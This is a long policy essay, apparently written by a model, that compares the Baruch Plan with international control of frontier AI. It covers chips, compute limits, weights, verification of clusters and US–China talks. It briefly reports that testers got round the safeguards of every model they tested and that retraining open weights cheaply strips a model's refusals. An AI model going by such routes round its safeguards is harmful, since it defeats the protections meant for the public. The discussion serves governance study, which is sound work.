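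### Proof that radical proposals can become official policy

Zaidi and Dafoe do not propose a Baruch Plan for AI, but they find it amazing that the debate on international control got as far as it did. They draw nine lessons from the episode:

1. Proposals that would normally look extreme can become official policy.
2. People support or oppose international control for different reasons.
3. Realists, who care mainly about their own country's power, can support it, and their help may be crucial.
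4. Secrecy and security play a central part in the debate.
5. Public opinion has a powerful influence.
6. Technical experts can shape policy, though opponents may call them naive.
7. Governments muddle through and rarely follow a grand strategy.
8. Agreement on a workable scheme is hard to reach.
9. Attempts to cooperate carry risks of their own.

The body of their study adds a tenth lesson, that even a preventive attack may gain support.

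Advocates of radical AI proposals most need the first lesson. Besides the impact of the bomb and the sense that ordinary politics had failed, Zaidi and Dafoe give two more reasons why the Acheson–Lilienthal Report was taken seriously. Governments were already founding new international organisations, with the United States in a strong position to lead, and atomic scientists had formed groups that campaigned for international control.

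As with atomic energy in 1946, experts worry about AI and people hope for great benefits from it, but there has been no recent world war. Chesterman thinks international structures may now be fracturing, nearly the opposite of the situation then. Many people also doubt that governments will act on AI without a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several of the people involved thought they could not stop it, and governments took more than a decade to create the IAEA. If she is right, a disaster would help advocates of AI control less than they might expect, and the lack of one is a weaker reason to doubt that governments will act.

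Powerful officials' reasons for supporting the plan also matter. Zaidi and Dafoe find that some realists wanted credit from a worried public. Byrnes wanted to keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress. Others may have thought that Baruch's version conceded as much as the United States safely could.

This last reason weakens the precedent considerably. Officials in Washington could accept the plan partly because the United States would give up so little in the early stages, and Soviet leaders disliked it for the same reason. Advocates of an AI treaty need a country with a large lead to make an offer that is both radical and acceptable to its rival, but the episode shows only that such a country can make a radical one.

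Guerreschi's campaign relies on similar allies. He hopes to win over people around Trump, such as JD Vance, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Steve Bannon, and he believes most of the influential people he has studied are privately uneasy about a race to superintelligence. He bases this on more than 500 articles and videos, which are weak evidence of what people think in private. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend building a coalition of people with different motives, but they warn that realists abandon such causes quickly. Truman, for example, lost interest in international control within months.

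A radical proposal that fails might still be useful if governments then agree on something smaller. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) presents the Baruch Plan as a failed first attempt, eventually followed by agreements on nuclear testing and non-proliferation. That order of events does not prove that the plan helped. The best evidence that it did is that American officials in the 1950s deliberately avoided the obstacles it had met in 1946, but they could have learned to do so from the failure of a less ambitious proposal.

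### What one failure can teach

As Zaidi and Dafoe warn, the plan's failure is a single observation, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how little it proves. Suppose a reader is undecided between two views. On the pessimistic view, a plan like Baruch's has a 5 per cent chance of success, and on the hopeful view it has a 30 per cent chance. The reader then learns that the plan failed. Failure had a 95 per cent chance on the pessimistic view and a 70 per cent chance on the hopeful one. If the reader began with even odds, the probability of the pessimistic view is now

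0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 0.58

The failure has moved the reader only from 50 to 58 per cent.

Similar cases add only limited evidence. The nearest parallel is aviation, which Chesterman discusses in a review of a book by Zaidi. In the 1930s and 1940s, British and American internationalists wanted to put air power under international control, and some proposed an international air force. Governments instead promised in the UN Charter to make national forces available to the Security Council under special agreements, but they have never concluded one. Aviation is a second failure, but it is not independent of the Baruch Plan's failure, because many of the same governments made both decisions in the same few years. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is more encouraging, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on it during the Cold War, but it did not put any industry under international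 management.

The decisions within the episode are more informative, because the records cover many of them. Boudreaux and colleagues claim that the Soviets refused because the plan would preserve American dominance. If this was the main reason, Soviet officials should have objected to it in private as well as in public, and equal terms should have made them more willing to agree. The private record partly fits, since Soviet officials did worry among themselves that the West would control the authority. But the Soviet programme began before the plan, and two of Baruch's staff doubted that halting American production would win the Soviets over. Unequal terms therefore explain part of the refusal, but nobody tested how much.

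A lesson that is sound for the 1940s applies to AI only if similar conditions hold. Zaidi and Dafoe describe several ways in which the debate went wrong that had little to do with uranium:

| What happened in the 1940s | When it could happen with AI |
|---|---|
| Groves won arguments by pointing out that his critics did not know the secret facts | Officials or companies know things about AI systems that critics cannot check |
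| Baruch made so much of the veto clause in public that he could hardly drop it | Negotiators campaign in public for particular terms |
| News of Soviet spying reduced American support for international control | People learn that a rival has stolen AI secrets during the talks |
| A dispute over domestic atomic law made international control more partisan | A country debates national AI law and a treaty at the same time |
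| Groves supported publication of the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project, and the Soviets printed 30,000 copies in translation | Officials misjudge which technical details will help a rival |

These lessons apply to AI more easily than the design of the authority does, because that design depended on controlling a scarce material. How well some of them apply still depends on the differences Zaidi and Dafoe list between the two cases. Groves could control access to the facts because the government ran the project in secret. Much of AI science is public and several companies compete in the field, so no single official is likely to have as much power over the debate. A company may still know far more than anyone else about its own systems.

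Two other differences on their list are relevant to the idea of an authority. People can easily see why a bomb is dangerous, but the risk of an AI accident can seem theoretical or fantastic, so advocates of control have more to explain. AI may also be harder to make safe, because it is a complex system that adapts. An atomic bomb in the authority's store would have been fairly safe as long as nobody seized it. An authority that ran the most capable AI systems would have to prevent accidents with them as well as keep them from governments.

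Some of the lessons have little evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest, based on Stimson and Byrnes, that advocates look for officials near retirement, who may support idealistic policies because they have little to lose. Stimson presented his most generous proposal on his last day in office, but Truman did not adopt it, and an official who is about to leave cannot defend a policy afterwards.

### Whether different terms would have worked

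People who want to revive the plan reply that negotiators can avoid repeating its failure by changing the terms. Guerreschi promises to learn from the mistakes of 1946 and to use "a more effective treaty-making model". ControlAI would change the order so that governments build trust before setting up a powerful organisation.

This reply is somewhat persuasive, because the American negotiators could have dropped Baruch's veto clause without giving up much, and they made little effort to find out what the Soviets would accept.

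The dispute over who should own the plants and Stalin's wish for a bomb were bigger obstacles in 1946 than the procedure. The UNAEC adopted the American principles with no votes against, but no voting procedure can make a great power sign a treaty. A better treaty-making process might produce a fairer draft, or reveal earlier what each side would refuse, but it would not by itself have removed either obstacle.

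The reply also becomes less of a defence of the Baruch Plan as it changes more of the plan's terms. The plan would still be recognisable without the veto clause, but removing international ownership would bring it much closer to Gromyko's 1947 proposal. ControlAI's standards and audits might be a sensible start, but the case for them comes from SALT, and they share only a distant goal with the Baruch Plan.

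The name could also be a handicap. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right that the Soviets saw the plan as a bid for American dominance, officials in a rival country may suspect a "Baruch Plan for AI" of the same aim before they read its terms. Advocates might then be in Baruch's position, having publicised something they would later need to give up.

Hatz defends nuclear comparisons more broadly, arguing that people can learn from them without copying the policies. If a nuclear policy worked but would not work for AI, finding out why is useful in itself. This is her reply to critics, who often dismiss the comparisons because they think AI differs too much from atomic energy. It is a good reply when the comparison is with the IAEA, which exists and has had some success. It does not help people who want to copy the 1946 design, since they need the two technologies to be alike in the relevant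 ways.

The Baruch Plan failed, so it also raises the opposite problem. If AI differs from atomic energy, a policy that failed for atomic energy might succeed for AI. For example, an AI agreement might need inspections that reveal less about a country's military targets, or the rivals might be more equal at the start. Critics who consider the two technologies too different to compare therefore cannot also use the Soviet refusal as evidence that international control of AI would fail.

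## What an authority could own or inspect in frontier AI

The consultants of 1946 could keep their list of dangerous activities short because every route to a bomb began with uranium. A similar design for AI would need an activity that is essential to building a dangerous system and that an authority could take charge of without also taking charge of ordinary computing. There are five plausible candidates.

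| Activity | Ownership | Inspection alone | What could escape both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | The authority runs the factories and decides who gets chips | Inspectors count the chips and follow each one to its buyer | Chips sold before the agreement |
| Running very large clusters | The authority runs the data centres and rents out computing time | Inspectors check what companies' chips are doing | Small or hidden clusters |
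| Large training runs | Only the authority trains models above a set size | Developers declare each run and inspectors check the declaration | Runs just below the limit, or split among several sites |
| Trained weights | The authority keeps the only copies and people use the models through it | Inspectors check how companies store the files | One stolen or published copy |
| Research on new methods | Only the authority's staff do the dangerous research | Laboratories report their work and inspectors question staff | Ideas that people remember, publish or rediscover |

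### Chips and clusters

In frontier AI, chip factories and data centres are the closest equivalents to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can deny people the best chips. And the number of operations in a training run gives a rough measure of what the model can do.

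Chip production passes the first test for now. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and that three companies make the fast memory. TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to the memory. Inspectors at a handful of sites could therefore count nearly every new AI chip, and governments could stop production if the counting failed. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. Uranium ore turned out to be much easier to find than the consultants expected, so chips may be the better bottleneck as long as their production stays concentrated. Ansari warns that it is becoming less so.

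Clusters do badly on the second test. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* places them between missile silos, which are easy to see and have one purpose, and biotechnology, where the same vessel can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. A cluster is a conspicuous industrial site, but it may serve customers, scientists, spies and the armed forces in the same week. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might ask about the number of chips, the connections between them and the network traffic. The answers would also show how fast the country could mobilise its computing and where its bottlenecks are. Coe and Vaynman described this problem for weapons inspections in general. It is harder to solve for a cluster than for an enrichment plant, where inspectors would find few unrelated secrets.

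An agreement could still recreate the "red light" of 1946 by requiring every advanced chip to stand in a registered building. An unregistered cluster would then be a violation whatever it was computing. The main difficulty is the chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research organisation, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the buildings it identified housed only 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so governments could do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner.

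### A limit that has to fall

Suppose a training run becomes dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, and a treaty reserves anything larger for the authority. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the limit after t years should be

10^26 / r^t

If the limit starts at 10^26 and falls threefold a year, after three years it is 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, compared with 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23, if it falls sixfold a year.

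Suppose that the run lasts 100 days and that each chip accounts for a kilowatt of the site's power and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is reasonable for an Nvidia H100.

| | Dangerous run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
| After three years, threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,100 | 1.1 megawatts |
| After three years, sixfold a year | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 130 | 0.13 megawatts |

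According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The dangerous run would fit in a data centre below that size within a year at the threefold rate, and in about seven months at the sixfold rate. A violator could also start immediately and accept a slower run, since 10,000 chips could finish the original run in about 290 days.

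*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a reduction of a little under threefold a year. The 95 per cent interval was 5 to 14 months, or roughly fivefold to 1.8-fold a year. The estimate is based on how well models released up to 2023 predicted text, so the rate may be different for the abilities a treaty would cover. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure, because even at the slow end of the interval the dangerous run would need only about 5,000 chips after three years.

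The price of a training run falls faster than the compute it requires, because chips also get cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the fall in the price of a given amount of chip performance at 30 per cent a year. Combined with the threefold annual fall in compute requirements, that would make the same training run about 79 times cheaper after three years, and many more people could afford it. The article also puts the fall in the price of AI output at 98 per cent a year, but that is the cost of using a model, not of training one.

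The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the figure to 10^26. Regulators who want to cover only the leading developers must raise the limit as those developers use more compute, but an authority that wants to prevent a particular capability must lower it as training becomes more efficient. If the authority leaves the limit at 10^26 FLOP, after three years a country that obeys the treaty can train a model as capable as one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at the start.

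Better designs can reduce the plutonium needed for a bomb only so far, because physics sets a minimum. Nobody has found such a minimum for AI, so an AI authority might every year have to take back activities it had already licensed, from more and more owners. The Acheson-Lilienthal report never settled how its atomic authority would take back a licensed activity.

### Weights and denaturing

The authority proposed in 1946 could have leased nuclear fuel and demanded it back, but a country that returned a model's weights might have kept a copy. Theft of weights is also harder to notice, because copying them leaves the original in place, while a government that seized a plutonium plant would have had to expel the authority's staff. Ownership would help mainly by reducing the number of places to guard.

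Controlling clusters offers little protection once a model's weights have leaked, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. In a test described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), eight H100 chips ran Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Inspectors looking for clusters of thousands of chips would not find one that small. However, anyone with so few chips could run only a limited amount of work at a time, which might reduce some dangers.

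Governments have begun to restrict weights without a treaty. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes the United States using export controls to decide which American models the public may have, and China moving towards closing its most capable ones. But no authority could recall the weights of open models already released, and MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

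The nearest equivalent of denaturing is a safeguarded model, which its developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests or surrounded with filters. Where the developer keeps the weights and people use the model remotely, safeguards have improved but remain imperfect. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested, although the best safeguards took its testers much longer to get round than earlier ones had.

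Safeguards are weaker when people have a model's weights, because further training can remove its refusals at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) left dangerous biological texts out of the training data. Their models withstood much more retraining than models with ordinary safeguards, but could still use the missing information if somebody supplied it.

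A model's refusals are a considerably weaker safeguard than denaturing uranium. Undoing denaturing would have taken a country without the right plants at least a year, whereas removing a model's refusals takes a few chips and some skill. Leaving knowledge out of a model is closer to what the consultants had in mind, but it works only for dangers that depend on specific knowledge. An authority could therefore have some confidence in letting countries use safeguarded models on the authority's computers, but it should be much more cautious about giving them the model files.

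### Research on new methods

New methods make the limit fall, so an authority that controls only compute has to keep up with research it does not control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept this and propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training.

AI 2040's *Plan A* proposes nearly the opposite: an American–Chinese deal that makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and delays superintelligence until 2040. Openness would let each country see what the others were doing, and nobody would have to define forbidden research. But a secret project could use every published improvement without contributing any, and each improvement would reduce the number of chips it had to hide. Restricting research would slow the fall in the limit, but inspectors would have to judge ideas,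 and a government could easily describe a forbidden experiment as a permitted one.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a milder approach. They would define in advance when AI systems that do AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed that threshold, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. Their focus on automated research would help an inspector because AI systems that do research need chips. If most new methods came from AI systems running on large clusters rather than from human researchers, an authority that controlled the clusters would also control some of the research.

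### Checking a declared cluster

After a country declares a cluster, outsiders have to find out what the cluster computes without seeing the weights or the training data. Researchers worked on several methods for doing this in 2026.

**Electrical measurements.** Training a model loads a chip differently from serving customers. Ansari reports that software using power and network data has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operator cooperated. If the software misclassified 5 per cent of honest jobs, checking 1,000 of them would raise about 50 false alarms. Inspectors who try to measure plutonium at a large plant face a similar problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the case of a dishonest operator, using recordings from chips running training hidden inside work declared as serving customers.

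**Traffic records and repeated work.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic in and out of a cluster as evidence of what it did. Inspectors could then pick some of the declared work, rerun it and compare the results. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of this kind on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures and successes. The red team's results will be better evidence than Amodo's own account, because Amodo builds these systems.

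Anthropic and its partners built FlashProve, which proves cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security reports that this takes about 72 times as much computing as producing the reply normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load. If operators had to prove one reply in 1,000, and could not predict which, their total computing would rise by only about 7 per cent. But each proof covers only one reply, so it does not rule out that the operator was training something else on the rest of the cluster.

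Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By then, at the threefold annual rate, the compute needed for a dangerous training run would have fallen by a factor of more than 400. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, also caution in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing.

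*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. So verification is possible now, but it would probably require shutdowns that few governments would accept.

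All these methods apply only to declared or discovered clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* explicitly excludes undeclared compute. Koopmanschap and Barten find that eight proposals for international agreements focus more on monitored sites than on hidden ones, yet they expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first as the limit falls. If inspectors tracked all new chips, they would need to search only for old ones, but a hidden stock too small to matter when the treaty began could matter a few years later.

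The methods also reveal more about the computing than about the model. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes how American inspectors could measure neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from a permitted one with the same first stage. No comparable measurement of a model's weights shows how the model will behave.

### The expert proposals of September 2026

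In September 2026 an American and a Chinese expert published recommendations that might sound like a plan for AI inspectors. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, identifies them as Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. The recommendations probably come from Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which presents an American and a Chinese view of acceptable uses of AI in national security.

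The Reuters report mentions no inspectorate. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposes that both countries forbid AI from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, agree on what "meaningful human control" means, and set up a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

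These rules govern use, so a country could keep all of them while training whatever it liked. They are closer to Gromyko's first treaty than to Baruch's plan, because each side would have to take the other's word for how its command systems worked. A hotline needs no inspectors, but it works only if someone answers, and according to the report, Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the present talks between the two governments can't be expected to produce limits on AI development.

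### Ownership or inspection

The best argument for ownership is that a model's behaviour is hard to inspect from outside. An authority that trained the most capable models itself would know what data and methods it had used, and could test a model during training and halt the run. If nobody else could lawfully train above the limit, any other run of that size would be a violation. The authority would need to own only the few sites that do the largest training runs, and could license the world's other data centres, much as the consultants would have licensed power reactors.

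This depends on weights and methods staying inside the authority. An engineer who left the atomic authority with the best bomb designs would have found no uranium at home, but an AI researcher would probably find a thousand chips there. At the threefold rate, those chips would nearly be enough after three years. The authority would also have to take over more sites whenever it lowered the limit.

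Inspection requires less of governments than ownership does, and it suits what is easiest to control. Under *Plan A*, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. The blog compares this to US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax, which remain cheap. The comparison is fair on cost, but it does not cover inspections on behalf of a rival power, which American pharmacies do not have to accept.

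*Plan A* would eventually also let either the United States or China halt the chips in any data centre. That would solve Baruch's problem with the veto more completely than his own plan did, since a government could stop a violation without winning a vote or starting a war. But either government could also use this power in an unrelated dispute to disable its rival's hospitals, banks and army that rely on the chips. Ansari considers such controls among the least ready mechanisms.

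Inspection looks like the better choice for chips and large clusters, because a registry and a count at the factory would provide most of the warning that ownership was meant to give. Ownership has an advantage for the largest training runs, but only while dangerous models still need very large clusters.

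## Whether a leader in AI could make a credible offer

The United States could make its offer in 1946 because it alone had the bomb, its government owned the plants, and many of its leaders expected the country to stay ahead for years. At the end of 2026, American companies lead in AI, but China also has strong models, the US government does not own the leading systems, and the American lead may be a matter of months.

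### What the United States has to offer

Nobody has a monopoly on frontier AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In 1946 the United States could have rid the world of atomic bombs, for a time, by giving up its own. But if American companies stopped training frontier models now, Chinese companies would still have theirs.

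Estimates of the American lead in AI differ partly because some concern models and others concern chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the Plan A proposal, puts the lead in models at perhaps eight months, which is its author's guess. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. Both could be right, since better methods can partly make up for worse chips. Companies may also use stronger models internally than they release, so a rival that compares only public models may underestimate the lead.

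Open models reduce the value of what Washington could offer. Anyone can keep using a model whose weights are public, so access to a closed American model is worth only its advantage over the best open one.

To offer a data centre or a model's weights, a president would also have to persuade the company that owns them, buy them, or get a law through Congress.

Washington controls the export of American chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies using advanced chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. Trump suggested the same week that he might let Nvidia sell China its Blackwell chips once newer ones had overtaken them,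 which he expected to take two or three years. Like the early stages of the American plan in 1946, that concession would require the leader to give up very little. It may not help China much either. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own.

### What the two governments have done

The United States and China announced their AI dialogue on 25 and 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term AI, and the Chinese State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". The two sides agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, to meet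 again in or by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither promised to limit anything.

Even the incident channel would require both governments to first make their companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to notify each other, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy who spoke to VOA. He expects one trigger for notification to be an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries will allow.

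On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese account in Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control.

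Trump rejected global rules on AI at a regional summit in the same city that day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, but added that "we have to watch it". This position rules out a new Baruch Plan under his presidency more clearly than it rules out a narrow deal between two countries, since he had just agreed to talks with China.

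The Shenzhen meeting did produce one understanding about the use of AI. Bessent said on 20 November that both presidents wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The rules that Sisson and Jiang proposed in September have the same weakness.

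Some leading figures in the AI industry want it to change course. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over an AI a thousand times more capable than people. He urged researchers to leave the "default path", and a Democratic member of Congress cited his essay while calling for an urgent pause. Such calls could make it easier for a president to propose restraint, but a rival will pay more attention to whether companies stop anything.

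Two other events of that month recall 1946. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, resigned over a scandal with an alleged Chinese spy. News of Soviet spying had made it harder for Truman to offer anything that relied on trust. Trump also told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He meant this as reassurance, but it shows the commitment problem, because he has about two years left in office and cannot bind his successor.

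### What a leader could give first

Several American researchers want to begin with limited cooperation. Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers a grand bargain to end competition in AI neither realistic nor desirable, and recommends narrow talks on the most extreme risks. It sees more common ground than before. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic said its results were similar to his company's. Brookings suggests exchanging testing protocols and red-teaming methods (ways of attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

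The possible first steps differ in how much each side would disclose and how much it could take back.

| Step | What the leader gives up | What the rival reveals | What the leader can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | Secrecy about its companies' accidents | The same | Future warnings only |
| Testing methods | Knowledge of how it looks for dangerous abilities | Its own methods | Nothing it has already explained |
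| Test results | A picture of what its best models can do | How far behind it is | Nothing it has already disclosed |
| Remote use of models or chips | Part of its advantage | Some of what its companies work on | Future use, but not what the rival has learned or trained |
| Chip sales | Computing power | Where the chips are, if the seller requires it | Future sales only |
| A pause in training | Time, if the rival carries on | Enough about its data centres to show that it has paused too | The pause, but not the lost time |
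| Publishing research | Its lead in methods | Its own methods | Nothing it has already published |

Testing methods are probably a better place to start than test results. If each country has the other's tests, it can run them on its own models, and it will understand the results better if the two later exchange them. A country that receives only results cannot check them. But sharing tests still requires some trust. Hatz reports that Ding, in a 2024 study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, found that sharing the more complex technologies took a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. For example, a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could show a hostile reader which abilities matter most.

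Remote access to chips is easier to reverse than a sale because the owner can cut off the customer, although the customer keeps any model it has trained. The American rule of 16 November restricts remote access.

A unilateral pause would be a much larger concession. If the United States led by eight months and its companies paused for three while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the lead would fall to about five months. Because the United States would be giving up part of its lead, China would learn more about American intentions from a pause than the Soviets would have learned from a halt to bomb production in 1946. The United States could also make the pause visible by inviting Chinese inspectors into American data centres before China opened its own. The companies would have to agree, and many in Congress would probably ask, as Vinson did in 1945, what the country was getting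 in return.

China would find it harder to reciprocate. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese security research centre, expects mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities to be difficult in the near term. If Chinese data centres also do military work, Beijing will have the same reason Stalin had to keep inspectors out.

### Whether a short lead helps

A country with a short lead should be more likely to make an offer, because it gives up less by doing so. Its promise should also be easier to believe, because it has less to gain by backing out later.

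But the lead may run out before the controls work. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the plan, says the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare. An eight-month lead would be gone by then, so the United States could not keep it as security until the last stage, as Baruch meant to do with the bomb. The American monopoly of 1946 had the same weakness. Groves thought the stages would take at least five years, but the monopoly lasted only three more.

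Both countries could pause AI development while they negotiate, which would preserve the gap between them. The leader would then be in no hurry to finish the talks, while the rival would want to resume development as soon as possible or be allowed to catch up during the pause. China could object, as RAND's researchers say the Soviets did, that the arrangement would make American dominance permanent.

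China may also see no need for a deal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else, and doubts that a rising power would accept very invasive controls to avoid a defeat it does not expect. A Plan A co-author replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but the United States would have more, since whoever is falling behind gains most from an agreement.

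The reply depends on the two countries agreeing about who is falling behind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 10 to either country, losing is worth nothing, and an agreement is worth 5.5 to each. If the United States and China each think they have a 60 per cent chance of winning, each values the race at 6 and refuses the agreement. Their estimates add up to 120 per cent, so at least one country is too optimistic. If both thought the chances were even, each would value the race at 5 and accept. A short lead makes agreement easier because it makes an even chance more believable. A leader that reasonably put its chances at 90 per cent would refuse.

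Fear of a shared disaster also makes agreement more likely. If both countries also think the race has a one in five chance of ending in a catastrophe worth nothing to either, the overconfident country values the race at only 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, and both accept. This is a good reason to begin with talks on extreme risks, as Carnegie recommends, even if they do not address who is ahead.

If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, even a lead of a few months could be decisive, because it might leave a rival far behind. The Plan A author thinks such a gap could be fatal to the country behind, while the critic is unsure. Close races may also be dangerous in themselves. Hatz reports that a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues finds particular dangers when competitors are closely matched.

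### Letting others catch up

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, presents Plan A as a scenario that it recommends but does not forecast. It does not expect the winner of the AI race to have much of a lead, so it proposes that the United States trade its lead away. Plan A would do this by publishing all AI research and letting dozens of companies reach the frontier, whereas Baruch would have kept the American advantage until the end.

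hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, a reader's digest of the plan, gives this order:

1. Each country declares its computing infrastructure.
2. The whole world pauses the training of new models, while existing models probably keep running.
3. After long negotiations, companies resume training, with their methods open to everyone.

In the scenario the two countries agree in 2029. Trump's term ends that January, so his successor would probably have to make the deal.

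The plan addresses two of the Soviet objections of 1946, because both sides disclose at the same stage and the rival has a good chance of ending up level with the leader. The contributor on Astral Codex Ten thinks China would accept because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this only moves the problem to Washington. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but they are the concessions Congress is least likely to approve. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Truman faced a similar choice in 1946 and picked terms that Washington could accept. Friedman's objection is strong as long as Americans think they can win, but it weakens if they come to believe that a race would probably end with nobody in control of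 the AI. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explains why he holds that view in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

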